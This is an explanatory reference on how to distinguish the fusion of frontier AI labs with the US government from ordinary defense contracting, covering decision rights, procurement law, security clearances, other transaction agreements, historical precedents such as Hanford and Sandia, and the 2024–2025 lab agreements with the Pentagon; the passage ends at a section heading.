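# How to tell the fusion of frontier AI labs with the state from ordinary defense contracting

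## What fusion means, and why the line is hard to draw

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta are the usual American examples. Training a model produces a file of weights, the numbers that the model learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards without asking the developer. Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests over a network to machines that the developer or a cloud company runs, so the developer can still change the model or cut the customer off.

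The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys from these companies much as it buys from other vendors. Its interest has grown as the models have become more capable. The 2026 Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, used Anthropic's model Mythos to look for weak points in Chinese networks. The essay adds that Anthropic placed engineers inside the agency to help.

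The engineers matter as much as the model. They know why it fails at a task and how to adapt it, and they are needed to build the next one, because a copied model is soon out of date. Much of their knowledge is not written down. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized Chinese lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. A defense agency that wants to stay at the frontier therefore wants the model, the people and some assurance about future models. A contract can provide much of this, but it is hard to say at what point the arrangement gives the state control of the lab.

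### Decision rights

From here on, fusion means an arrangement, whatever its legal form, in which the government decides, or must agree to, what a lab builds, who holds it and who may use it. In ordinary defense contracting, a firm sells goods or services to a defense agency under standard terms, keeps its own management and agenda, and may decline the work.

Both definitions rest on decision rights. A decision right is the power to make, block or reverse a given decision, and a party that is only informed or consulted does not have one. OpenAI's July 2026 statement on national security shows how easily advice and decision rights can be confused. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company described its role as helping to inform national security decisions, not making them alone, which is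 a description of consultation. But the same statement lists contract terms that forbid mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, and such terms give the company a decision right if it can enforce them.

Every customer has some say over what it buys. An air force that orders a bomber sets its range and payload without taking over the manufacturer. The government's say starts to look like fusion when it extends beyond the product it is paying for to the lab's general models, other customers and research plans.

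Public ownership is separate from fusion, though the two overlap. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for public ownership so that the models serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. A publicly owned lab could have an independent board that treated the Department of Defense as one customer among many. The state could also control labs without owning them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and direct the distribution of scarce materials and facilities. By taking up the computing power needed for frontier training, the government might in effect ban such training outside its own project, even if the labs remained privately owned. Hastings-Woodhouse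 notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

When the government and a company depend on each other, each has leverage over the other. This can lead to fusion if the government uses its leverage to gain a veto, but dependence doesn't itself give it one. After the Cold War, the American defense industry shrank within a couple of decades from dozens of firms to five large ones: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The Pentagon would struggle to replace any of them, and they would struggle without its business. Yet Boeing, which may sell stealth fighters only to the government, develops and sells airliners as it likes.

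Of the related arrangements, regulation is the hardest to distinguish from fusion, because a regulator often has a veto. The US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can market it. But the agency applies published criteria to all applicants, and it does not choose the company's research program or take possession of the drug. A similar license for AI models would give the government a say over use but would not meet the other two parts of the definition.

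Fusion is hard to distinguish from ordinary contracting when the state acts against a single lab, quickly and without published criteria. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that Washington temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models in June 2026. Export controls are a regulatory instrument, but these worked as a veto over one company's product. More improvised actions like this may follow, since the administration has said it would rather not regulate. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies in preference to regulating them. The state may use private agreements to seek what it does not obtain through public rules, and outsiders find those agreements harder to interpret.

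### From a government project to a question of authority

The present debate goes back largely to *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Fortune (2025) compares its intended role to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert American elites to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years AI would match people across intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), and that shortly after it would far exceed them (superintelligence). In the chapter on the state's role, *IV. The Project*, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

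Aschenbrenner wrote that the project might look like "literal nationalization" but need not, which is more careful than the call for nationalization people often remember. He expected a smoother arrangement, in which the labs might have much the same relationship with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does now. The cloud companies, the labs and the government could set up a joint venture, perhaps "via defense contracting or similar", which would make the work "functionally a project of the national security state". He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also defended it, arguing that no private firm could protect the weights from a determined foreign intelligence service and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in existence.

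The first of those arguments is supported by a RAND Corporation finding, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, that without government help companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. RAND is a research institute. But help with security is much less than a merged national project, and the forecast has not come true so far. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked it against events up to May 21, 2026, and found no voluntary merger of labs, no trillions from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of the essay's deadlines have not yet passed.

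Two months after Aschenbrenner, Cheng and Katzke (2024) replied in *Soft Nationalization* that they expected state control to grow one policy lever at a time, so a single takeover was the wrong thing to look for. Companies each worth more than a trillion dollars own or back the leading labs. Seizing the labs would meet legal and political resistance, and the country might lose its technical lead as a result. The paper sets out thirteen groups of levers, each running from mild to severe. Oversight, for instance, ranges from monitoring to permanent government liaisons inside the lab, a practice with a precedent in the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Other levers include approval of large training runs, clearances for key researchers, and a "golden share", a special class of stock that carries a veto over major decisions.

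Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first was that the obstacles to outright nationalization would matter little if the government became truly alarmed about superintelligence, so the forecast depends on how alarmed it gets. The reply was that ownership differs from control, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control. The second objection was that plain contracts and some forms of oversight should not be called nationalization, even "soft" nationalization. The reply accepted that the term was not the best one for many of the individual levers. The essay therefore ranks degrees of government control but does not mark where buying and supervising end and soft nationalization begins.

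In May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* announced a "Great Fusing" of government and technology companies into a "codependent superstructure". In its account, the government needs expertise to stay ahead of China, and the companies need energy, chips and minerals. These needs don't establish which side can overrule the other, and by the definition above, most of what Axios described is dependence rather than fusion.

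The Cairo Review essay that gave the question its current form treats "nationalization" as a partly misleading term and focuses instead on custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights. It expects the United States to proceed in stages. In the first, visibility, the government would rely on reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. In the second, conditional permission, it would have a say over certain deployments and the release of weights. The third, operational integration, would bring classified development streams, secure facilities and government direction of computing capacity. Formal seizure would follow only if these stages failed, or after a crisis. This is one analyst's forecast, and steps from different stages can happen out of order. For example, classified work with the labs is already under way, while reporting remains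 largely voluntary.

### Why the contract does not settle it

The writers who took fusion most seriously rule out distinguishing it from ordinary contracting by whether the state uses a contract or acts by statute or seizure. Aschenbrenner considers a defense contract a likely vehicle for the government project. Cheng and Katzke put one-off contracts at the bottom of a ladder that ends in a single national AI agency, and the Cairo Review counts dependence on defense procurement as part of its third stage. American law already allows contracts so broad that private firms run weapons laboratories owned by the state.

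The comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it fits little in Aschenbrenner's scheme beyond the ownership of the labs. In *Situational Awareness*, rival labs merge, and the core researchers move to a secure site, where they face extreme vetting and constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. Boeing's engineers face no such restrictions, and the company still competes with its rivals. Aschenbrenner also made a comparison with nuclear weapons, observing in a note that private companies make components for them but may never possess a finished one. His project looked unusually private by that standard. State control in the same arrangement is loose compared with warhead production but very tight compared with aircraft manufacturing, so a reader needs to know which comparison an author is making.

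The word "voluntary" also makes the line hard to draw. Aschenbrenner put it in quotation marks when he wrote that the labs would agree to merge. The executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and created a voluntary process for labs to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. The order gave the government no formal decision right. Yet the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and continuous consultation around major launches. If a lab thinks it cannot refuse, the government may have an unwritten veto. But the executives may be overstating the pressure, and only an actual refusal would show whether they are.

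Official language can also suggest fusion where none has occurred. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and the office's head spoke of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence". The renaming did not transfer any decisions from companies to the state. Existing programs and partnerships were to continue without interruption, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

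### What turns on the answer

Fusion most immediately changes who can stop a harmful use. A lab that is only a vendor can write limits into its contract and walk away, as Anthropic tried to do in early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Under fusion that outside check is gone, so any check has to come from inside the joint enterprise. For a fully centralized project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with legal power to block new training runs, a formal channel for dissent, and protection for whistleblowers. She also wants plans in case model weights are stolen or insiders try to seize power.

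Private control also has dangers. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that labs which reached superintelligence could themselves launch cyberattacks or wield political influence, and that regulators understand the technology less well than the labs do. The same fear underlies Aschenbrenner's case for a public chain of command. He argues that elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long checked governments, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at the first test. Supporters of public and private control disagree about which checks would hold under pressure. There is little evidence for either answer, since no state has yet run a frontier lab on these terms.

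Accountability also depends on who makes the decision. The government restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to the Cairo Review, intelligence agencies, White House officials, Anthropic and a cloud provider seem to have improvised the procedure. If the restriction had been a mistake, or if lifting it had led to an attack, it would have been hard to say who was responsible. In an ordinary contract the vendor answers for the product and the agency for its use, but in a fused arrangement the government should answer for both. It can do so only if it admits it made the decision.

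Finally, foreign governments act on their own reading of the relationship between labs and the state. According to the same essay, Chinese analysts take Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon and the presence of its engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override the state's claims. American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. The essay describes both readings as incomplete. In its account, Beijing steers its labs through procurement, standards and access to computing power while leaving them formally private. If each side mistakes the other's contracting for fusion, each has a reason to pull its own labs closer. Buyers in other countries may prefer Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, because Washington cannot withdraw them.

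### Seven tests and a scale

No published test for fusion appears to be generally accepted. The seven tests below and their scale are original to this reference. Each test concerns whether a government holds a particular power over a lab.

1. Research and release: does the government decide, or must it agree to, what the lab trains and when it releases it?
2. Custody of the weights: who can copy, alter, update or withdraw the model?
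3. Exclusivity: may the lab sell the same model to others, and can the government buy elsewhere?
4. Cleared and shared staff: does the government decide who may work on the lab's models, or do the same people serve both sides?
5. Joint command: can a body on which officials sit give the lab orders?
6. State shareholding: does the government own part of the lab, and do its shares carry votes or a veto?
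7. Refusal: can the lab turn down a use or a contract and stay in business?

Each test is graded from 0 to 3. Grade 0 means the feature is absent, grade 1 means it is present to a degree normal in defense contracting, and grade 2 means it exceeds that degree. Grade 3 means the government decides or must agree. The seventh test is scored in the same direction, so a lab that can freely refuse gets a low grade.

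On staff, for example, a lab with no cleared employees scores 0. One that keeps a cleared team for classified contracts scores 1, because defense firms routinely do so. The score would rise to 2 if government vetting spread to researchers on the lab's commercial models, and to 3 if officials decided who could do core research at all. Aschenbrenner's project would score 3 on staff and probably on research, custody and command, but it could score 0 on shareholding if the joint venture gave the state no stock.

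Each grade applies to one arrangement at a given date, so the same lab can get different grades under two agreements. The grades measure the power the government actually holds, including through a credible threat. If the only evidence is a press release, the grade should be marked as uncertain.

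## What an ordinary defense contract already gives the government

A grade of 1 means that a power is normal in defense contracting, so using the scale requires knowing what is normal. Lockheed Martin, a useful benchmark, earns close to three-quarters of its revenue from the US government. Federal inspectors work in its plants, the government vets many of its employees, and military orders can take priority over its other business. It assembles the F-35 fighter in a Fort Worth factory that belongs to the Air Force. Yet Lockheed Martin has private shareholders, appoints its own managers and chooses which competitions to enter. If a frontier lab accepts the same terms, it has become a defense contractor, but those terms alone don't show that it has fused with the state.

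Most of the government's powers under an ordinary defense contract come from standard clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, and in its defense supplement, the DFARS. Others come from statutes and security regulations. All these powers are stronger than a private customer's rights, but each has limits.

### Specifications, inspection and termination

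The Department of Defense decides what a product it orders must do and writes those requirements into the contract. Under the FAR's standard inspection clause for supplies, officials may test goods during manufacture as well as on delivery. They may reject goods that don't meet the requirements or make the contractor correct them. For large programs, inspectors work in the factory. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers contracts for the department, keeps a resident office at the Fort Worth plant.

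A standard supply contract also lets the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) alter drawings or specifications without the contractor's consent, as long as the change stays within the contract's general scope and the government adjusts the price. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's terms for commercial products, however, both sides must agree to a change in writing. A lab that sells its standard model on commercial terms can therefore refuse an alteration that a missile manufacturer might have to make.

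The government may end a contract it no longer wants, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. This right is called termination for convenience. The contractor recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but loses the profit it expected on the rest. The contractor has no equivalent right to end the contract when the work no longer suits it.

Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* uses Google's work on Project Maven to show how little freedom a contractor has after signing. Maven applied image recognition to drone footage, and more than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel it. The contract is not public, but Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. The standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working diligently and follow the contracting officer's decisions while a claim against the government is pending. Stopping would also have damaged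 the performance record that officials consult before awarding later contracts. Google kept working, declined to seek follow-on contracts for Maven, and won other defense and intelligence work over the next three years.

A firm that cannot quit in the middle of a contract is still within grade 1 on the refusal test, because it remains free not to bid for the next one. A dispute doesn't normally end the relationship either. In 1991 the department terminated its A-12 stealth aircraft contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas for default, but Trope notes that it usually goes on considering such companies' bids for other contracts.

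### Rights in data and software

A government may own an aircraft but lack the right to use the technical data it needs to maintain the aircraft as it wishes. Trope recounts a 2006 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Army and Air Force had not acquired enough of these rights for the C-17, F-22 and C-130J, among others. This limited their freedom to change how they maintained the aircraft and left some control over maintenance with the manufacturers.

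The DFARS sorts rights in technical data and noncommercial software mainly by who paid for the development:

- **Unlimited rights** normally apply when the government paid for all of it. The government may use, alter and disclose the material for any purpose, and let others do the same.
- **Government purpose rights** normally apply when both sides paid. The government may share the material with another contractor for government work, but it may not authorize commercial use. After five years, unless the parties agree on another period, these become unlimited rights.
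- **Limited rights** in technical data and **restricted rights** in software apply when the developer paid. The government may use the material itself, with narrow exceptions for sharing it.

The parties can also negotiate a special license. For commercial software, though, the department normally takes the license that the vendor offers the public, unless that license conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet the department's needs. A general-purpose model that a lab trained with private money and sells to everyone would ordinarily start with the lab's public license.

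The government does not become the owner in any of these categories. A right to use software has little practical value if the contract never required the developer to deliver it, so anyone judging an AI agreement has to look for the list of deliverables as well as the license.

In August 2025 the department published a guide to intellectual property in AI programs. According to Trope, the department wants to be able to repair and upgrade a military AI system throughout its life without depending on the original developer or any other single vendor. It had the same aim in its disputes over aircraft data. Broad rights in a system that the government paid a lab to build would be normal. Claiming the right to alter the lab's privately financed general model would go further, and would need some explanation beyond standard procurement practice.

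### Clearances and foreign owners

The government reaches furthest into a contractor's internal affairs through classified work. A company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it may handle classified information. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* quotes the rule that "a contractor or prospective contractor cannot apply" for its own clearance, so a government agency or a company that already holds one has to sponsor it. The senior manager, the officials in charge of security and insider threats, and employees who will see classified material must also hold personal clearances.

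A company still has obligations after it receives its clearance. Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows government reviewers to arrive unannounced and examine employees and all areas under the company's control. A company that refuses to take part in a review cannot keep its clearance. Cleared companies must also report changes of ownership and senior managers, any material change in foreign influence, and adverse information about cleared employees. If an employee no longer wants to do classified work, the company must report that and the reason.

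These rules apply across a large industry, though they would look extraordinary in most commercial relationships. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Counts of cleared contractor staff are less exact, usually about one million. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which grants facility clearances and oversees most classified contracts, had 479 people for the industrial security mission. In fiscal year 2025 it conducted over 4,600 security reviews and documented 815 violations. Most cleared facilities therefore went without a review that year, although the government has the right to inspect them and the department's guidance sets a general interval of 12 or 18 months.

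A firm can hold a facility clearance without having built a secure site. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, the advisory committee for the clearance program, a speaker described how small contractors and universities can do secret and top-secret work on a service provider's systems. A facility clearance alone therefore leaves a lab at grade 1 on the staff test.

If a foreign investor could influence a cleared company, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency requires measures to contain that influence. Some of these measures give the government a say in who sits on the company's board. Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent keeps representation on the board, but government-approved US citizens serve as outside directors and oversee classified matters. A proxy agreement transfers most of the parent's voting power to government-approved US citizens. BAE Systems,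 Inc., the American arm of a British arms company, has long operated under a special security agreement.

Government approval of some directors can be normal when a defense contractor has a foreign owner, because it protects classified information from that owner. The same approval at a lab with no foreign owner would go beyond what an ordinary defense contract gives the government.

### Rated orders

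Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. Under the detailed rules, in Part 700 of title 15 of the federal regulations, each order is rated DO or DX. DX orders take precedence over DO orders, and both take precedence over unrated work. A supplier must reschedule other customers' orders if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a small parts manufacturer may receive a rated order without dealing with the government directly.

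The department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year. Most attract no attention, because the supplier wanted the business and could deliver on time. By that standard, a rating on a contract with a lab or a chip company would be ordinary.

The supplier may also reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular prices and terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. An ordinary rating therefore helps the government get an existing product ahead of other customers, but it is a doubtful basis for compelling a firm to design a new one. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, describes the department's threat in February 2026 to use the Act to change Anthropic's terms of service. This was a much more ambitious use of the statute.

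### Other transaction agreements

The department can also buy outside most of these standard rules by using an other transaction agreement (OTA). GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes an OTA as starting with a "blank sheet of paper". Congress created the authority partly to attract companies that found government contracting slow and costly, or worried about their intellectual property. Spending through OTAs rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made OTAs a default for the department's software acquisition pathway, and the next month the president issued an executive order directing the department to prefer them more widely.

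The legal basis for prototypes is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The definition of a prototype includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a trial of an existing AI model can qualify.

The department can use the authority only if one of four conditions holds: a "nontraditional" defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project; all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors; sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost; or a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement. "Nontraditional" is a legal category and has little to do with size. GAO lists Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor, with $1.7 billion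 in OTA obligations from fiscal years 2021 through 2024.

An agreement often starts with a problem the government wants solved instead of a detailed specification. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) gives the example of the Global Hawk drone. In 1994 the department's advanced research agency issued a two-page request for an aircraft that could reach 60,000 feet and stay in the air for 24 hours, at a price of $10 million, and companies proposed their own designs. Today officials may ask for a short white paper or a demonstration, then negotiate with the firms they like.

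More expensive prototypes need approval from more senior officials. Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that the authority is essential to the project's success. The July 2025 agreements with frontier labs, which have ceilings of $200 million each, fall in this range. Above $500 million, a senior procurement official must find the authority essential to critical national security objectives, and Congress must receive 30 days' notice.

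If the department chose the participants competitively and they complete the prototype successfully, it may give them the production work without another competition. Under the guide, a prototype can count as successful if it meets the main technical goals or the agreed measures, or if it produces an especially favorable or unexpected result. The follow-on can be another OTA or a standard contract. This gives the first winner a considerable advantage, which the department can extend long after rivals have improved their products, though the department doesn't have to buy anything further.

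The guide leaves these terms to negotiation:

- who may use the intellectual property, and what the developer must deliver
- who owns equipment bought or made during the project
- whether the government may change the terms without the developer's consent, and what it pays if it does
- how the parties settle disputes, since the usual disputes statute does not apply
- when either side may terminate, and what it then owes

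Classified work still falls under Part 117, and procurement ethics rules still apply. Agreements worth more than $5 million must usually let the head of GAO examine the company's records.

An OTA can therefore give a lab more freedom than Lockheed Martin has under a standard contract, including the right to terminate the agreement. It can also give the government more power, for instance by letting it take intellectual property as a remedy if the project ends early. Readers can't tell from the label which of these happened. The label also isn't evidence of unusual closeness to the state, since Lockheed Martin received $3.1 billion in OTA obligations over the four years GAO studied.

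The terms may also change after the prototype. Officials planned to move ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined to standard contracts for production, partly because they wanted a better view of costs. The sample does not represent all OTAs, but it suggests that a lab's first agreement may not be permanent. An agreement's headline value can change too. The Army's production OTA with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets was worth up to $21.9 billion before the Army cut back the program.

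### From vendor to government laboratory

These powers matter more as a firm does more of its business with the government, even though the law treats both commercial vendors and prime contractors as independent firms. A commercial vendor sells the government what it sells everyone else and can lose the account without changing its plans. A prime contractor such as Lockheed Martin builds products to order for a customer it can hardly replace. It can decline to bid on a particular contract, but it could not give up all government work and remain the same company.

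A federally funded research and development center is closer to the government than an ordinary contractor is. RAND, MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, among others, run such centers under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. The sponsor may share sensitive plans and data that it would not give other contractors. In return, the center generally may not compete with private companies for federal contracts, and it needs the sponsor's agreement to work for others. The sponsor reviews whether it still needs the center before renewing the agreement, normally at least every five years. These terms go well beyond what Lockheed Martin accepts, though they are partly meant to protect the center's objectivity from commercial pressure.

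At a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the state owns the site and equipment, and a private organization runs it. Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The department sets the missions and budgets and approves senior appointments, while the contractor hires the scientists and other staff and manages the daily work. When a laboratory changes contractors, most of the staff stay.

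Government ownership of a building doesn't reliably show whether a company has fused with the state or is an ordinary contractor. Lockheed Martin's Fort Worth plant is government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO), as the nuclear weapons laboratories are, but the company designed the fighter it builds there and sells it. At the laboratories, the government controls the work and its results as well as the property.

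### Two contracts that came close to fusion

In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run plants that would make plutonium for the atomic bomb, mainly at Hanford in Washington State. DuPont's directors were wary because nobody had built such a plant before, and the company had been accused in congressional hearings in the 1930s of profiting from the First World War. DuPont agreed on terms that left it almost no commercial interest in the work. The government would reimburse its costs, pay it a fee of one dollar and protect it against liability. The government owned the plant, the plutonium and the patents. DuPont did not want to be in the atomic business after the war, and General Electric took over at Hanford in September 1946.

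The government had nearly complete control. It chose the product, decided how urgent it was and was the only customer. DuPont had almost no influence over the purpose of the work, but it made important technical decisions about how to do it. Its engineers insisted on room for about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists' design required. When the first large reactor began to shut itself down in September 1944 because a fission product was absorbing neutrons, the extra tubes allowed it to run at full power.

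Hanford would score 3 on research and release, custody and exclusivity, and 0 on state shareholding, because the government needed no DuPont stock. These scores apply to the Hanford contract, not to DuPont as a whole, which kept running a large chemical business. A frontier lab could also run a secret project for the state while keeping its commercial models separate. This would be harder if both depended on the same researchers and base model, since control over one would then extend to most of the company.

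The Sandia case lasted much longer. Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico, engineered the non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons. The University of California managed it but no longer wanted to. In May 1949 President Truman wrote to the president of AT&T, the telephone monopoly, offering "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest". Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, took over that November through a subsidiary, for no fee or profit. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors owned the laboratory and set its mission, while AT&T supplied senior managers and industrial methods.

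AT&T may not have accepted entirely freely. The Justice Department had sued earlier in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company, so AT&T had a reason to please Washington. The government's dependence on AT&T also gave the company some leverage. Defense officials later urged the Justice Department to go easy on AT&T because of its military work, and the 1956 settlement let it keep Western Electric. The no-profit contract was thus part of a larger bargain that its terms did not show.

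AT&T chose to stop managing Sandia National Laboratories when its contract expired in 1993, and Martin Marietta replaced it. The laboratory kept the same mission and largely the same employees. Unlike an ordinary vendor, AT&T could leave but could not stop the work or take the laboratory's products with it. The equivalent for an AI lab would be a contract that let the company leave while the government kept the weights, the computing facilities and enough of the staff to continue the work.

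### What counts as normal

The table uses Lockheed Martin as the baseline for each test. Its fourth column gives examples of terms that would exceed grade 1. Whether they reach grade 2 or 3 depends on whether the government can actually make or block the decision. State shareholdings in defense firms are now debated, but no standard procurement clause gives the government stock.

| Test | What Lockheed Martin also accepts | Main legal source | What would go further |
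|---|---|---|---|
| Research and release | The government specifies what it buys, tests it and may order changes within the contract's scope | FAR inspection and changes clauses | Approval of the firm's general products or private research |
| Custody | The government holds delivered copies and uses them under a license or data rights | DFARS data-rights clauses | Control of the developer's own master copy |
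| Exclusivity | Foreign weapons sales need approval, and rated orders come first | Arms Export Control Act; Defense Production Act, Title I | A contract that bars sales of a general commercial product |
| Cleared and shared staff | The government vets staff for classified work and inspects cleared sites | 32 CFR Part 117 | Vetting of staff who work only on commercial products |
| Joint command | Resident officials oversee performance of the contract | FAR contract administration rules | Officials on a body that can direct the whole firm |
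| State shareholding | None as a term of supply | No standard clause | Government stock, especially with votes or a veto |
| Refusal | The firm must finish current work and accept most rated orders, but need not bid for new contracts | FAR disputes clause; Defense Production Act, Title I | Penalties that make it impossible to decline new work or uses |

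## The 2024–2025 agreements and how to read them

Between August 2024 and August 2025, frontier labs announced a series of arrangements for government work. In four of them, a lab agreed to build something for the Department of Defense under a prototype OTA, each with a $200 million ceiling. In most of the others, a lab relaxed its license terms, teamed up with a defense company, launched a product for government customers or cut its prices. The press tends to call all of these "partnerships," though the government was not a party to some of them.

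### The arrangements in order

In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing, as R&D World recounts. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors. Anyone could already download Llama's weights, but Meta's usage policy had prohibited military use. Meta needed no contract with any agency to change that policy.

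The same month, Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) to bring its Claude models into secure government environments. Palantir makes data-analysis software for the military and intelligence agencies, and AWS is Amazon's cloud business. In December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defense technology company. Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025) mentions that Anduril received a $100 million defense contract that month. That contract was Anduril's, so it should not be counted as OpenAI's government income.

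The date of an announcement can be a poor guide to when the work began. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first AI company with frontier models on classified government networks. That was five months before it announced its arrangement with Palantir and AWS.

OpenAI's agreement with the US national laboratories followed in January 2025. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI supplies a model to this GOCO laboratory but does not run the laboratory, whereas AT&T ran Sandia. CSIS also reports that Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry. That money funds a whole program,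 and none of it counts as OpenAI's unless OpenAI receives a separate award.

In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work. Anthropic says the models are custom-built for national security customers and run on AWS infrastructure. Like ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI announced that January, Claude Gov is a product that agencies can buy, so it has no contract ceiling of its own.

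The direct defense awards came that summer. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* lists the award to OpenAI, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* lists those to Anthropic, Google and a company that was almost certainly acting for xAI. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, announced a series of nearly free offers, including one that made Claude available to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025).

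| Date | Parties | Legal form | Ceiling and money committed | Purpose | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | NIST; OpenAI and Anthropic | Research and testing agreements | None known | Testing models | R&D World (secondary) |
| November 2024 | Meta; defense agencies and contractors | Change of usage policy | None | Permission to use Llama for defense | Meta's license and policy |
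| November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and AWS | Agreement among companies | None known | Claude in secure government systems | Anthropic |
| December 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril | Agreement between companies | None known | AI for national security missions | The companies' announcement |
| January 2025 | OpenAI; US national laboratories | Agreement with the laboratories | None known | Scientific and national security research | CSIS (secondary) |
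| June 2025 | Anthropic; national security agencies | Product line (Claude Gov) | Depends on each sale | Classified work | Anthropic |
| June 16, 2025 | OpenAI Public Sector LLC; Department of Defense | Prototype OTA | $200 million; $1,999,998 at award | Prototypes for warfighting and administration | Department of Defense |
| July 14, 2025 | Anthropic PBC, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC (xAI); Department of Defense | Three prototype OTAs | $200 million each; $1,999,998 each at award | The same | Department of Defense |
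| August 2025 | GSA; Anthropic, with similar offers from other labs | Government-wide purchasing agreement | $1 for Claude | Everyday use by federal staff | GSA |

### When OpenAI signed, and who signed for xAI

OpenAI received its defense award in June 2025, a month before the date that The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives for all four deals. The Defense Department published its notice of the award on June 16, the same day OpenAI (2025) announced its government initiative. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) also places the award in June.

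The July date probably comes from the Pentagon itself. On July 14 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which made the awards, issued a release about all four companies. The release referred to "today's awards" (CDAO, 2025), although OpenAI's agreement was by then four weeks old. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported the four together the next day, as have many later accounts. Officials had planned the awards as a group. The day after OpenAI's notice, one official told Breaking Defense that other frontier companies would follow within weeks (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025), and the four agreement numbers run in sequence. But the correct award date is June 16 for OpenAI and July 14 for the others.

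The notices also show which companies the agreements bind. They do not name xAI, but they list an agreement with AIQ Phase LLC, of San Francisco, on the same terms as the others. The CDAO named only four companies and the notices account for the other three, so AIQ Phase must be xAI's contracting company. Google and OpenAI also used separate public-sector companies, while Anthropic signed in its own name. Whether a promise from OpenAI Public Sector LLC also binds the company that trains OpenAI's models depends on the text of the agreement, which matters a great deal for any clause about what the lab will build.

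### Find the instrument before the press release

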